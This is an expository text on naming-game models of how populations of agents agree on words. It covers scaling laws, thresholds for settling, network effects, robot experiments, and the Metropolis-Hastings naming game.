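### Why consensus is certain

To prove that the population always ends up sharing one word, it is enough to show that a lucky sequence of episodes can lead there from any state. Suppose an agent, Ann, has the word "wa" and says it twice in a row to each of the other N − 1 agents. A hearer that doesn't have the word adds it the first time. The second time, the hearer has it, so both agents delete all their other words. After these 2(N − 1) episodes, every agent has only "wa".

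This sequence is very unlikely, but its probability is above zero from every state. Call the smallest such probability *p*. The chance that the population has not reached consensus after 2(N − 1) episodes is then at most 1 − *p*, and after *k* stretches of that length it is at most (1 − *p*)^*k*. This bound shrinks towards zero as *k* grows, however small *p* is. Since consensus is permanent, the population reaches it with probability 1.

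The proof doesn't give a useful estimate of how long agreement takes. Four agents can form 12 ordered pairs of speaker and hearer, so even if Ann has no other word to choose, the chance of one particular sequence of six episodes is (1/12)^6, about one in three million. The run in the table took eight episodes. With 1,000 agents, the chance is one in a number with almost 12,000 digits, but simulated populations of that size agree within tens of thousands of episodes because a great many other sequences also lead to agreement.

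The proof would also work for agents that remember only the last word they heard, since one agent could convert the rest by speaking to each of them once. It therefore gives no reason to prefer these particular rules, even though agents that remember only the last word take far longer to agree.

### How large the inventories get

Counting the words gained and lost shows what sets the pace. Let *n* be the average number of words an agent holds when the total is at its peak. About N/2 different words are then in circulation among the N agents. If all of them are equally common, and the speaker's and hearer's inventories are independent, the hearer knows the speaker's word with probability *n* ÷ (N/2), or 2*n*/N.

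A failure adds one word to the total. A success leaves two agents with one word each, so it removes 2(*n* − 1) words, which is close to 2*n* when *n* is large. At the peak the expected gain equals the expected loss:

(1 − 2*n*/N) × 1 = (2*n*/N) × 2*n*

In a large population 2*n*/N is tiny, so the left side is almost 1. That leaves 4*n*²/N ≈ 1, so *n* ≈ √N/2. The whole population holds N times as many words, about N^1.5/2.

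With 10,000 agents, this gives 50 words per agent at the peak. The hearer then knows the speaker's word in one episode out of a hundred. Each success removes about 100 words, roughly as many as the failures between successes add.

Nearly all the episodes before the peak fail, and each failure adds one word, so the agents need at least about N^1.5/2 episodes to reach the peak of N^1.5/2 words. Baronchelli and colleagues derive the same power of N from the success rate. Before the peak, the rate grows in proportion to *t*/N², and at the peak it is about 2*n*/N, or 1/√N. It reaches that value when *t* is proportional to N^1.5. For 10,000 agents, N^1.5/2 is 500,000, and in one simulated run of that size the peak came after 620,000 episodes.

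In this rough calculation, the factor of one half is less reliable than the exponent. The calculation ignores that some words are more common than others and that inventories become correlated as agents learn from one another. The exponent is better supported because the measured height and time of the peak both grow as about N^1.5.

### How long consensus takes

After the peak, the population still has to get rid of all but one of its words. An agent can delete words only in a successful episode, so an agent with dozens of words needs at least one success before the population can reach consensus. Baronchelli and colleagues (2008) estimated how long the unluckiest agent has to wait for that success.

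The chance that a given agent takes part in an episode is of the order of 1/N. The chance that the episode succeeds is about 1/√N at the peak and stays near that level for quite a while. Multiplying the two gives 1/N^1.5. After *t* more episodes, the number of agents still without a success is therefore about

N × (1 − 1/N^1.5)^*t*

and this falls to a single agent when *t* is around N^1.5 × ln N. The main factor is again N^1.5. Simulations agree with it but cannot confirm the logarithm, partly because the measured times drift above and below the N^1.5 line as N increases.

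The team calls this argument more naive than the one for the peak. It shows that every agent needs a success before consensus, but not that consensus follows once every agent has had one. To test the argument, they ran a game with 100,000 agents, and some had their first success only shortly before consensus, as the argument requires. They also tried a game in which half the agents start with the word A and half with B, so that nobody invents anything. Successes are then common from early on, so a constant replaces 1/√N and the prediction becomes N × ln N episodes. This time the simulations confirmed the logarithm.

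Foxall has since proved that in the two-word game, a large population almost certainly agrees within about 3.1 × N × ln N episodes, even from the least favourable starting mixture. For 10,000 agents that is under 300,000 episodes, whereas the run of that size that started from empty inventories took 1.3 million. Most of the time therefore goes into getting from thousands of words down to a few.

### What makes a lead grow

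The two-word game also shows why one word pulls ahead at all. Let *a* be the share of agents that hold only A, *b* the share that hold only B, and *c* the share that hold both. If chance fluctuations are small enough to ignore, the shares change at these rates, with N episodes as the unit of time:

change in *a* = −*ab* + *c*² + *ac*

change in *b* = −*ab* + *c*² + *bc*

The term −*ab* covers meetings between an A agent and a B agent, after which the hearer holds both words. When two agents that hold both words meet, they always succeed and keep only the word the speaker chose, which on average adds *c*² to each single-word group. The term *ac* comes from A agents meeting agents that hold both. If the A agent speaks, the other drops B. If the A agent listens, the speaker is equally likely to drop B or to pass B on to the A agent, so those cases cancel out.

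Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

change in (*a* − *b*) = *c* × (*a* − *b*)

The lead grows in proportion to its size, and it grows faster when more agents hold both words, because those agents have not yet settled on one and are more likely to encounter the majority word. If 30 per cent of agents hold both words and A leads by 20 percentage points, the lead is growing by 6 points per N episodes.

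If *a* and *b* are exactly equal, the equations keep them equal forever, with about 38 per cent of agents holding only one word, 38 per cent holding only the other, and 24 per cent holding both. In a simulation, chance soon gives one word a small lead, which then reinforces itself. Similarly, when two populations that have each settled on a different word merge, the larger group's word tends to win. In a small population the smaller group's word can still win by chance, but Baronchelli and colleagues found that this becomes rarer as the population grows.

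In the full game, words invented early have an advantage because they have more time to spread. Over 100,000 runs with 1,000 agents, a word's chance of winning fell exponentially with the time of its invention. A word invented 150 episodes after another had a little over a third of the earlier word's chance. The advantage was larger in larger populations. But consensus doesn't depend on this advantage, because agents that each start with a different word also end up sharing a single word.

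### Why the change is sharper in large populations

Before the jump in the success rate, some words are more common than others, but none is far ahead of the rest. The team ranked the words by popularity during the run with 10,000 agents. At 800,000 episodes, popularity declined smoothly with rank. By around 1.1 million, the most popular word was far above this pattern, while the rest still followed it. From then on, its popularity makes it more popular still, as in Steels's scored game, except that each success makes both agents drop the competing words entirely.

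Baronchelli and colleagues found that the number of episodes in this jump grows as N^1.25, while the number in the whole run grows as N^1.5. The jump therefore takes up a smaller share of the run as the population grows, in proportion to 1/N^0.25. With a million agents, that share is a tenth of what it is with 100. On a graph that scales every run to the same width, the curve gets steeper as N increases.

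To explain the N^1.25, the team pictures a network in which two agents have one link for every word they share. When a pair succeeds with the leading word, both agents delete their other words, which removes all the links that depended on them. The team estimates that the number of links lost this way grows as N^1.25, assuming that every agent already knows the winning word by this stage. The calculation also uses a simulation result that, just before the jump, the share of agents holding *k* words falls off as about 1/*k*^(7/6). Nobody has derived that exponent from the rules.

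The simulations are therefore the better evidence. When the team measured time from the midpoint of the jump in units of N^1.25, the success curves for populations of 50 to 100,000 agents nearly coincided. Marchetti and colleagues also saw the curve steepen as the population grew from 50 to 2,000 agents. Foxall's proofs cover the invention of words, their spread, and the final contest between two words, but not the collapse from many words to a few, which he considered harder to analyse.

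### What this means for one agent

Each of the 1.3 million episodes involved two of the 10,000 agents, so the average agent took part in 260. In general, when the total number of episodes grows as N^1.5, the number per agent grows as √N. The next table uses that one run to estimate results for smaller and larger populations. Only the consensus time for 10,000 agents was measured, and the words per agent are calculated from the balance of gains and losses.

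| Agents | Episodes to consensus | Episodes per agent | Words per agent at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,300 | 26 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 41,000 | 82 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 1,300,000 | 260 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,300,000,000 | 2,600 | 500 |

In a population 100 times larger, each agent must thus play ten times as many games before consensus. If all agents play at a steady pace, with many pairs active at once, consensus takes ten times as long. Foxall proved that for large N, the time to consensus at a steady pace grows at least about as fast as √N.

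Whether this counts as scaling well depends on who the agents are. The 2006 team took it as good news for populations of software agents, and a program can easily handle 2,600 short exchanges. The last column is less plausible as a model of people, because nobody learns 500 names for one thing before settling on one. Baronchelli (2017) points out in *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* that the memory each agent needs grows without limit as the population grows. This happens because any agent can meet any other, and it stops when each agent has a fixed set of neighbours.

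### Which rules do the work

The model shows that a population can reach consensus with much simpler agents than Steels used. The agents don't need to score their words or say the most successful one, since they can choose at random from their list. Nothing like natural selection has to favour good communicators either. Baronchelli notes that scores may be a more realistic picture of how minds work, but that the collective behaviour appears without them.

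In the minimal naming game, deletion replaces scores. After each success, agents delete all rival words at once, whereas the Talking Heads only lowered the rivals' scores a little. Deletion is therefore the strongest form of lateral inhibition.

Deleting words helps only if it affects what agents say next. In *Strategies for fast convergence in semiotic dynamics*, Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues kept the rules for adding and deleting words but changed how the speaker chooses a word.

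| The speaker says | Growth of the time to consensus |
|---|---|
| A random word from its inventory | N^1.5 |
| The last word it added | N^2 |
| The word of its last success, or before any success the last word it added | N^1.3 |

An agent that always says its newest word behaves as though it had no list. It will next say the word it has just heard, whether or not it already knew that word, so deletions no longer matter. However popular a word is, it is as likely to lose a speaker as to gain one. Its share of the population drifts at random until it reaches zero or 100 per cent. One word takes over after on the order of N^2 interactions, which is 100 million for 10,000 agents.

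Repeating the word that last succeeded has the opposite effect, because successful words then get more use and agents reach consensus faster. Since even this small amount of memory for what worked helps, scores could well be useful without being necessary.

Agents that remember only the last word they heard reach consensus with probability 1. They are simpler than the agents in the 2006 paper, which describes its game as using as little processing power as possible and so as setting a lower bound on the complexity agents need. That claim is not quite right if the aim is only to agree eventually. The longer list and the deletions speed up consensus, because an agent can hold several words until a success lets it commit to one.

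That commitment is only between two agents, and most of the population may later drop the word they settled on. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), a defence of a naming-game study with language models, points out that agreement within pairs can hinder wider agreement if agents keep using the word that first worked for them. The minimal game avoids this because agents never stop learning. In the four-agent run, Ben and Ann shared "wa" from the first episode, and both still added "mo" as soon as they heard it.

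Deletion in turn depends on both agents knowing that the episode succeeded. In the 2006 description, they can tell from what the hearer does, such as handing over the right object. In the simulation, success means only that the program found the word in the hearer's list, and this check never goes wrong. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) still uses N^1.5 as its benchmark but replaces this check with a language model's yes-or-no answer. Some of the models often missed words that were on the list.

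## Changing the rules: feedback, readiness to settle and who meets whom

In the minimal naming game, an agent drops every competing word after a single success, learns unknown words from anyone, and is equally likely to meet any other agent. Researchers have weakened these rules one by one to see whether the population still ends up with a single word.

### Agents that only sometimes settle

In *Non-equilibrium phase transition in negotiation dynamics* (2007), Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues changed what happens after a success. The two agents discard their competing words with probability β and otherwise leave their lists unchanged. With β = 1, this is the ordinary game. The team calls a lower β an "irresolute attitude".

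If β is 0, no agent discards words, and every agent ends up holding every word. Consensus must therefore start to fail at some β between 0 and 1. The two-word game, with words A and B, is enough to find that value. Let n_A be the share of agents that hold only A, n_B the share that hold only B, and n_AB the share that hold both. A's lead is m = n_A − n_B, and N episodes again make one unit of time.

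As in the ordinary game, A's lead doesn't change on average when an A agent meets a B agent, or when two agents with both words meet. This leaves meetings between an agent with one word and an agent with both. If the one word is A, there are three possibilities:

- The A agent speaks. The other agent knows the word and drops B with probability β, so A gains β agents on average.
- The agent with both words speaks and says A, as it does half the time. It then drops B with probability β, so A gains β/2.
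- The agent with both words speaks and says B. The A agent learns B and now holds both words, so A loses 1/2.

Each order of speaking occurs at the rate n_A × n_AB, so these meetings change A's lead at the rate

(β + β/2 − 1/2) × n_A × n_AB = ((3β − 1)/2) × n_A × n_AB

Meetings between B agents and agents with both words help B in the same way. Subtracting B's gain from A's leaves

dm/dt = ((3β − 1)/2) × n_AB × m

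With β = 1 the fraction equals 1, which gives the ordinary game's equation. The fraction falls to zero at β = 1/3. Below that it is negative, so any lead shrinks.

The lead shrinks because agents with both words say B half the time, however rare B has become. In 200 meetings between A agents and agents with both words, with each side speaking in 100, A loses 50 agents whatever β is and gains 150β. A therefore gains more agents than it loses if β is 0.6, when the gain is 90, but not if β is 0.2, when the gain is only 30. With β at 0.2, even full agreement on A is unstable, because once a few agents pick up B, they pass it on faster than they drop it.

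Below the threshold, the shares of the three groups become steady, although individual agents keep changing their lists. Solving the two-word equations for β = 0.3 gives about a quarter of agents with only A, a quarter with only B, and half with both. A finite population will still agree eventually if β is above 0, because a lucky enough sequence of episodes remains possible. But that sequence has to overcome a steady pull towards equal shares, which never happens in the limit of an infinite population.

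In simulations by Baronchelli and colleagues, the full game, with its unlimited supply of words, also has its threshold at 1/3. Two words survive just below it, and the number of surviving words rises exponentially as β falls further. Halving the distance between β and 1/3 doubles the time to consensus in the two-word game but raises it by only about a quarter in the full game, and nobody has explained the difference.

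The threshold barely changes when agents can speak only to their neighbours. Brigatti and Hernández (2016), in *Finite size scaling analysis of a nonequilibrium phase transition*, placed agents on square grids of 20 by 20 to 60 by 60 and ran each simulation for 40 billion steps. They estimated the threshold for an infinite grid at 0.329 and found that the change from consensus to coexistence is abrupt.

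De Nobili and colleagues have since extended the condition to hearers that also mistake unknown words for familiar ones. If a hearer recognises a known word with probability π and wrongly accepts an unknown one with probability φ, a lead grows only when 3π − 2φ − 1 is above zero. When φ is zero, this gives the old threshold of 1/3. One language model recognised known words only about 30 per cent of the time at its most random setting, yet groups of up to 150 such agents still agreed. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts a sharp threshold only for very large populations.

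Agents can therefore ignore more than half of their successes and still reach consensus, but they need some readiness to give up words that work. In this model, the designer sets that readiness.

### When only one partner discards words

After a success in the ordinary game, both agents shorten their lists, so the hearer has to tell the speaker that it had the word. In *Role of feedback and broadcasting in the naming game*, Baronchelli (2010) tested whether this reply matters by letting only one of the two agents discard words.

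Counting gains and losses as before shows what to expect. The table below lists A's gains and losses when an A agent meets an agent with both words. Its last column shows how the time to consensus grows when β = 1.

| Who discards | Gain when the A agent speaks | Gain when the other says A | Loss when the other says B | Net effect | Threshold for β | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | β | β/2 | 1/2 | (3β − 1)/2 | 1/3 | N^1.5 |
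| Hearer only | β | 0 | 1/2 | (2β − 1)/2 | 1/2 | N^1.5 |
| Speaker only | 0 | β/2 | 1/2 | (β − 1)/2 | 1 | about N^2 |

If only the speaker discards words, the net effect is negative for every β below 1 and zero at β = 1. Even agents that settle after every success are therefore exactly at the threshold, where a word's lead has no tendency to grow. The population still agrees in the end, but only by chance, as it does when agents always say their newest word.

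The speaker-only game loses the case that most often lets agents settle. An agent with only A always says A, so a hearer with both words could always settle on A, but this rule doesn't let hearers discard words. Simulations with 3,000 agents agreed well with all three thresholds. The early part of the game hardly changes, since the total number of words peaks at a height and a time that both grow as N^1.5, whichever agent discards words.

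The hearer-only game needs no reply, because a hearer can check its own list and, if the word is there, discard the rest. The speaker keeps its surplus words until some later episode in which it is the hearer. Without the reply, however, agents have to settle more often, after more than half of their successes rather than more than a third.

In terms of the five questions, this removes one kind of feedback but leaves joint attention in place. Agents can do without the reply only if they already know which object the speaker means. Baronchelli notes that the result depends on excluding homonymy. Because no word ever names two objects, a hearer that knows the word has also understood it. If "wa" could name either a chair or a lamp, a hearer that knew it as a name for the chair would wrongly count a success when the speaker meant the lamp, and would delete its other names for the chair. A hearer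 that had never heard "wa" would not know which object's list to add it to. Baronchelli's 2017 overview explicitly assumes that the agents share an environment and that the speaker can point out the object after a failure.

### Hearers that refuse to learn

Steels held that such models assume sociality, which includes trusting others enough to adopt their words. The minimal game assumes complete trust, because a hearer always learns a word it doesn't know. Brigatti (2008), in *Consequence of reputation in an open-ended Naming Game*, objected that this suits a pupil listening to a teacher but not two people who meet as equals. He also pointed out that new words keep appearing in real communities, such as a group of researchers naming new things.

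Each of his agents has a reputation, a number set at random at the start. The speaker's reputation rises by one after a success and falls by one after a failure. If the speaker still ranks above the hearer after a failure, the hearer learns the word. If the speaker ranks lower, the hearer ignores the word and the speaker invents another.

These populations also reach consensus. In groups of fewer than about 10,000 agents, the time to consensus grows as roughly N^1.2, but in larger groups the exponent rises to 1.5, as in the ordinary game. Brigatti explains this by splitting the run at the point when the total number of words peaks. The time to reach the peak grows as about N^1.5 with or without reputations. The time from the peak to consensus grows only as about N^1.1, but in a large population the first stage takes up most of the run.

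The population had to store the fewest words when the agents' initial reputations followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. With a much wider spread, a handful of words could coexist for a long time, because highly ranked agents rarely learn from anyone and each gathers its own followers. In another test, with 500 agents, some started at +5 and the rest at −5. Having a few high-scoring agents to teach the others helped, but a population made up mostly of such teachers had trouble agreeing. Memory needs were lowest when a tenth of the agents had the high score and highest when nine tenths did.

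A population can evidently come to share words even if hearers don't accept every word. It is harder to say how much of the result comes from their refusals, because Brigatti changed two rules at once, and speakers whose words are rejected also coin new ones. The model still relies on trust. Hearers trust speakers who rank above them, and the model assumes that every agent knows how it ranks against its partner.

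### Neighbours, patches and borders

In a large, fully mixed population, two agents rarely meet twice, but agents on a line or a grid keep meeting the same few neighbours and so quickly agree locally. Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues, in *Topology Induced Coarsening in Language Games*, found that meeting only neighbours makes agreement across the whole population much slower.

On a line, the agents soon form patches that each use one word. The border between two patches may contain a few agents that hold both words, but it stays thin. When a border has one such agent, the next change is three times as likely to leave it with none as to widen it. The team calculated that a border contains no such agent about 59 per cent of the time, one 34 per cent of the time, and two or more 7 per cent of the time. Simulations gave almost the same figures.

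Neither patch has an advantage, so the border between them wanders at random. When two borders meet, the patch between them disappears. After *t* episodes, a random walk of this kind has typically covered a distance proportional to √(t/N), and the patches are about that long. In *d* dimensions, a population of N agents is N^(1/d) agents across, and consensus requires a patch of that size:

√(t/N) = N^(1/d), so t = N^(1 + 2/d)

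The formula gives N^3 on a line and N^2 on a grid. In four dimensions it gives N^1.5, the same as with full mixing, and the team expects it to hold only up to four dimensions.

Agents with few neighbours also need little memory, since they hear only the words used nearby. Marchetti and colleagues followed an agent on a line and found that it never held more than two words at once. This removes the ever-longer word lists that are the least plausible feature of the fully mixed game.

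### Shortcuts, hubs and closed groups

People have limited circles of acquaintances, but unlike on a line or a grid, a few links to distant groups usually connect any two people through a short chain. A small-world network imitates this. *Agreement dynamics on small-world networks*, by Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues, uses a version in which agents form a ring with links to their nearest neighbours, and each link has a small probability *p* of leading to a random agent instead.

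At first the game proceeds as it would on an ordinary ring. The shortcuts are about 1/*p* agents apart (100 agents when *p* is 0.01), so they make little difference until the patches reach that length, which takes around N/*p*² episodes. The shortcuts then slow the patches' growth for a while, because borders tend to get stuck near them. Yet they shorten the whole run, whose length grows as about N^1.4 instead of N^3.

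In *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks*, Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 to 50,000 agents and found the same exponent on random networks and on networks where a few agents, called hubs, have very many links. The last column below shows how many times more episodes a population needs when it is ten times larger.

| Who can meet | Time to consensus | Words per agent at the peak | Ten times the agents |
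|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | N^1.5 | Grows as √N | 32 times |
| Neighbours on a line | N^3 | Limited | 1,000 times |
| Neighbours on a grid | N^2 | Limited | 100 times |
| Small-world, random or hub-heavy network | about N^1.4 | Limited on average | 25 times |

The difference between 1.4 and 1.5 may not be real, since the estimate has a margin of error of 0.1 and a logarithm in the true formula could also explain the difference. Such networks are about as fast as full mixing. Their advantage in memory is much clearer, since the average agent needs to remember only a few words, however large the population.

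On a network with hubs, the outcome depends on whether the program picks the speaker or the hearer first. The second agent is a random neighbour of the first, which makes it more likely to be a hub than an agent picked at random from the whole population. If the program picks the speaker first, hubs are mostly hearers. They collect words from many parts of the network, and the most words a hub has to store grows with the square root of its number of links. If the program picks the hearer first, hubs speak more often and the population agrees sooner. In a fully mixed population the order makes no difference, so the original rules didn't need to specify it.

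Short chains of links between agents do not guarantee quick agreement. Dall'Asta and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of links, consensus takes longer if an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, because fewer links lead elsewhere. Lin, Ren and colleagues report the same effect in *Naming Game on small-world networks*. Agreement is also slow in networks built from nested groups, even when any two agents are only a few links apart.

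Agreement took longest in a network of 100 groups, where everyone within a group could meet but only single links joined one group to another. Each group settled on its own word, and the population then kept 100 different words for a long time, with larger populations keeping them longer. During that time, nearly every exchange within a group would succeed.

*Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) and *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) study similar questions in networks of language models.

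### Speaking to all neighbours at once

If a speaker needs no reply, it can address all its neighbours at once. Lu, Korniss and Szymanski had already proposed a broadcasting version of the game for networks of sensors, but at least one hearer had to report back if it knew the word. Baronchelli removed this report and let only the hearers change their lists.

On random networks the time to consensus still grew as about N^1.4. On networks with hubs it grew as only about N^1.1, because a hub could now reach a large part of the population at once. The drawback is that total memory also grew as about N^1.1, so the number of words per agent rose slowly with population size.

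Broadcasting also changes whose word the population adopts. Baronchelli gave each agent its own word at the start and recorded which one the population chose. The agents' preferences and memories were the same whether they spoke in pairs or broadcast. An agent with ten times as many links as another was about a tenth as likely to have its word chosen when agents spoke in pairs, with the speaker picked first, but about ten times as likely with broadcasting.

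### A test with physical robots

Simulations usually run one episode at a time, and the agents don't physically collide. In *Emergence of Consensus in a Multi-Robot Network*, Trianni, De Simone and colleagues (2016) tried hearer-only broadcasting on Kilobots, small, cheap robots that shuffle across a flat surface and exchange short infrared messages with others nearby. Each robot has its own timer that makes it broadcast a word at regular intervals, so no central program picks the speakers.

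The robots' words did not refer to anything in the arena, so a robot never had to work out what another one meant, which had been the hard part in the Talking Heads experiment. This experiment tests how agreement spreads among moving robots, but not how a name gets attached to a thing.

The robots moved at random in a square arena 45 centimetres across and could communicate up to 10 centimetres apart. The team used groups of 5, 20 and 35, in which a robot had on average about 0.8, 3 and 5 others within range. At around 29 robots, the links between neighbours should start to join most of the group into one network, so the sizes cover both scattered and well-connected groups. The robots broadcast and changed direction every 2.5, 5 or 7.5 seconds. The team ran each of the nine combinations of group size and interval 20 times, for 180 runs in all. A robot with exactly one word lit up in that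 word's colour, so an observer could watch patches of colour form and disappear until only one colour was left.

The team compared the results with 200 simulated runs per combination. Real and simulated Kilobots took similar times to reach consensus, and both were slightly slower than simulated points that could pass through each other. Larger simulations suggest that collisions slow consensus by keeping robots together in clusters, which agree quickly among themselves but mix slowly with the rest. Because of this clustering, each robot also meets fewer different words and needs less memory.

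Broadcasting more often sped up consensus, but less than proportionally. In simulations with 300 point-like agents in a larger arena, making the interval between broadcasts four times as long only doubled the time to consensus, so each agent needed half as many broadcasts. A similar effect appeared unintentionally in the real robots, which at the shortest interval generally agreed sooner than the simulated Kilobots. The team attributes this to lost messages. Robots that broadcast at the same moment interfered with each other's signals, so fewer of them swapped one word for another.

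## Learning names without being told whether communication worked

In Baronchelli's hearer-only game, speakers never found out whether anyone understood them, but hearers knew which object the speaker meant and could recognise a success by checking their own word lists. Other experiments removed one or both of these advantages to see what could replace them.

### Topic shown, topic corrected, or neither

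In *Investigating social interaction strategies for bootstrapping lexicon development*, Vogt and Coumans (2003) compared three games that differ in what the hearer finds out. In all three, the agents start with the same 100 ready-made meanings and no words. The speaker uses its highest-scoring word for the topic, or invents one if it has none.

- In the observational game, the speaker shows the hearer the topic before speaking.
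- In the guessing game, both agents have the same five meanings in view. The hearer guesses which one the speaker has in mind, and learns the right answer if it guesses wrong.
- In the selfish game, the hearer also guesses among five meanings, but neither agent ever finds out whether the guess was right.

In the selfish game, a hearer can learn a word only from which meanings are in view when it hears the word. Suppose it hears "wa" with a chair, a lamp, a cup, a ball and a door in view, and later hears "wa" again with the chair and four new things. It scores each meaning by counting how often that meaning was in view when it heard "wa", then dividing by the total number of meanings in view across both occasions. The chair scores 2/10 and everything else 1/10, so the next time a chair is in view, the hearer will take "wa" to mean chair.

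The table shows success and coherence (how much the agents prefer the same words) after 50,000 games, averaged over ten runs. The first two games had almost the same results, so they share columns.

| Agents | Success, topic shown or corrected | Coherence, topic shown or corrected | Success, neither | Coherence, neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 98.5% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 100% | about 1.00 | at least 93.4% | about 0.05 |
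| 20 | 100% | about 0.90 | 62.7% | 0.02 |

Ten agents in the selfish game usually understood each other, but they had no common vocabulary and as a group used about 350 words for 100 meanings. Vogt and Coumans attribute this partly to the lack of lateral inhibition, the lowering of scores for a word's rivals. An agent can do this only if it knows what the word meant on that occasion, and in the selfish game it isn't told. A hearer therefore learns everybody's words without pressure to give up its own.

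The selfish game worked much better when generations changed. Every 10,000 games, the program removed the adults, turned the learners into adults and added new learners without words. After ten generations, coherence in a population of ten reached about 0.85, and nearly all games succeeded. With 20 agents, coherence was still low at that point but rising quickly. Turnover may not be the only reason for the improvement, because in these runs only adults spoke and only learners listened. Each learner therefore heard a few adults who hardly ever changed their words, which is easier than learning from nine others who are all still learning.

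This fits reports, cited by Vogt and Coumans, of communities where adults rarely speak directly to children who cannot yet talk. The children still learn to speak, though their first words come somewhat later. Overhearing may well be enough to learn an established vocabulary, but the simulations suggest that it works poorly for creating a new one.

Both agents in the observational game still learn whether the hearer knew the word, and the speaker lowers the word's score if the hearer didn't, so the comparison does not show what happens without any feedback. The selfish game is also easier in the simulations. When Vogt had earlier tried that game on real robots with only three or four objects, the robots did no better than chance, probably because the same objects were in view almost every time.

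### A hearer that can refuse a name

In *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2022) also removed feedback about whether communication worked. Their two agents know that they are looking at the same object, each from its own position, but nobody rewards them, corrects them or confirms that a name was right. The team chose this setup because children learn most of their words without explicit correction but can share attention with an adult from early in infancy.

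The hearer's own judgment takes the place of feedback. The rule for it comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics for sampling from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The algorithm repeatedly proposes a value and then accepts or rejects it. In the naming game, the speaker does the proposing and the hearer the accepting:

1. Both agents observe an object, and each forms its own view of it, meaning an internal summary of what it perceives.
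2. The speaker proposes a name. It picks at random, but favours names that are probable given its own view.
3. The hearer compares the proposal with the name it currently uses for the object, and switches to the proposed name with probability *r*.
4. After going through all the objects, the hearer revises what each name means to it, and how it perceives the objects, to fit the names it now holds. The agents then swap roles.

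The acceptance probability is

*r* = min(1, P(hearer's view | proposed name) ÷ P(hearer's view | current name))

Here P(hearer's view | name) is the probability the hearer would assign to its view of the object if that name were right. Under this rule, the hearer always accepts a name that fits at least as well as its current one, and only sometimes accepts one that fits worse.

Suppose two agents are looking at a piece of fruit that could be a "wa" or a "mo". Given what the speaker sees, the probability is 0.8 that it is a "wa" and 0.2 that it is a "mo". The probability of the hearer seeing what it sees is 0.2 if the fruit is a "wa" and 0.6 if it is a "mo". If the hearer currently says "mo" and the speaker proposes "wa", the ratio *r* is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, so the hearer accepts one time in three. If the hearer currently says "wa" and the speaker proposes "mo", *r* is 3, and the hearer always accepts.

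### How two agents can share an inference

Someone who knew both agents' evidence could combine it with Bayes' rule, by multiplying the speaker's probability for each name by how well that name fits the hearer's view. This gives 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for "wa" and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "mo". Dividing 0.16 by the total of 0.28 gives "wa" a probability of about 57 per cent. Neither agent can do this calculation, because neither knows the other's numbers.

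The exchanges still produce the same answer. Suppose there are 700 exchanges about this fruit while both agents' beliefs stay fixed, and the hearer starts 400 of them holding "wa" and the other 300 holding "mo".

- In the 400, the speaker proposes "mo" 80 times and the hearer always accepts, so it switches to "mo" 80 times.
- In the 300, the speaker proposes "wa" 240 times and the hearer accepts a third of these proposals, so it switches to "wa" 80 times.

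The hearer switches to "wa" as often as it switches away from it, so it continues to hold "wa" in four exchanges out of seven (57 per cent). If it accepted every proposal, it would hold "wa" 80 per cent of the time and its own evidence would have no effect. If it ignored the speaker and considered both names equally likely beforehand, it would give "wa" a probability of only 25 per cent.

The hearer doesn't need the speaker's numbers because they cancel out. In the general algorithm, the acceptance ratio is

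(target for new × chance of proposing old) ÷ (target for old × chance of proposing new)

Write *s* for the speaker's probability for a name and *h* for how well the name fits the hearer's view. The target, which is the combined probability, is proportional to *s* × *h*, and the speaker proposes each name with probability *s*. The ratio is then

(*s*_new × *h*_new × *s*_old) ÷ (*s*_old × *h*_old × *s*_new) = *h*_new ÷ *h*_old

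Taniguchi and colleagues proved that the whole game, including the revision of meanings in step 4, is a Metropolis–Hastings algorithm for a statistical model that joins the two agents. They call this decentralised Bayesian inference. The agents draw names from the distribution that a single observer with both sets of evidence would calculate, but neither agent holds it.

This guarantee differs from the one in the minimal naming game, where consensus is certain and permanent. In the fruit example, the hearer will keep switching names as long as the evidence is divided. The names settle only if the agents revise their meanings and perceptions until they find one name much more probable than the others.

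### Digits and fruit

To test the game, the team gave one agent 10,000 images of handwritten digits and the other the same images rotated by 45 degrees. A second test used 2,350 images of ten kinds of fruit and vegetables, rotated by 25 degrees for one agent. The table gives two measures, averaged over ten trials. The first is how much the agents agreed on names, and the second is how well each agent's groups matched the real kinds. Both are 1 for a perfect result and about 0 for chance.

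| Condition | Digits: same names | Digits: correct groups | Fruit: same names | Fruit: correct groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearer follows the formula | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Hearer accepts everything | 0.81 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.58 | 0.50–0.52 |
| No communication | 0.04 | 0.65–0.68 | −0.08 | 0.64–0.65 |
| One program uses both views | – | 0.81 | – | 0.74 |

Agents that could refuse names did about as well as a single program with access to both views. Agents that accepted every name still ended up with many names in common. On the fruit images, however, they were worse at telling the kinds apart than agents that never communicated, because each had to adopt its partner's early mistakes.

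The team made the task easier by giving the agents exactly ten names for ten kinds of object, so the agents never had to work out how many kinds there were.

### From two agents to a society

The proof for two agents doesn't extend directly to a population, because a third agent would need proposals that already reflect what both of the others observed. *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings naming game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) solves this by nesting the games. Two agents play until they have a name based on both their observations, then propose it to a third, who accepts or refuses it by the usual rule. The three can then propose the name from their game to a fourth, and so on.

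Inukai and colleagues proved that such a chain approximates Bayesian inference from everyone's observations. Nested games take a lot of computation, so the researchers also tried two shortcuts, and the agents still came to share names. The improvements were smaller on photographs of everyday objects than on artificial data. The proof depends on the nested order of play, so it does not cover agents that meet in random pairs, as in the ordinary naming game.

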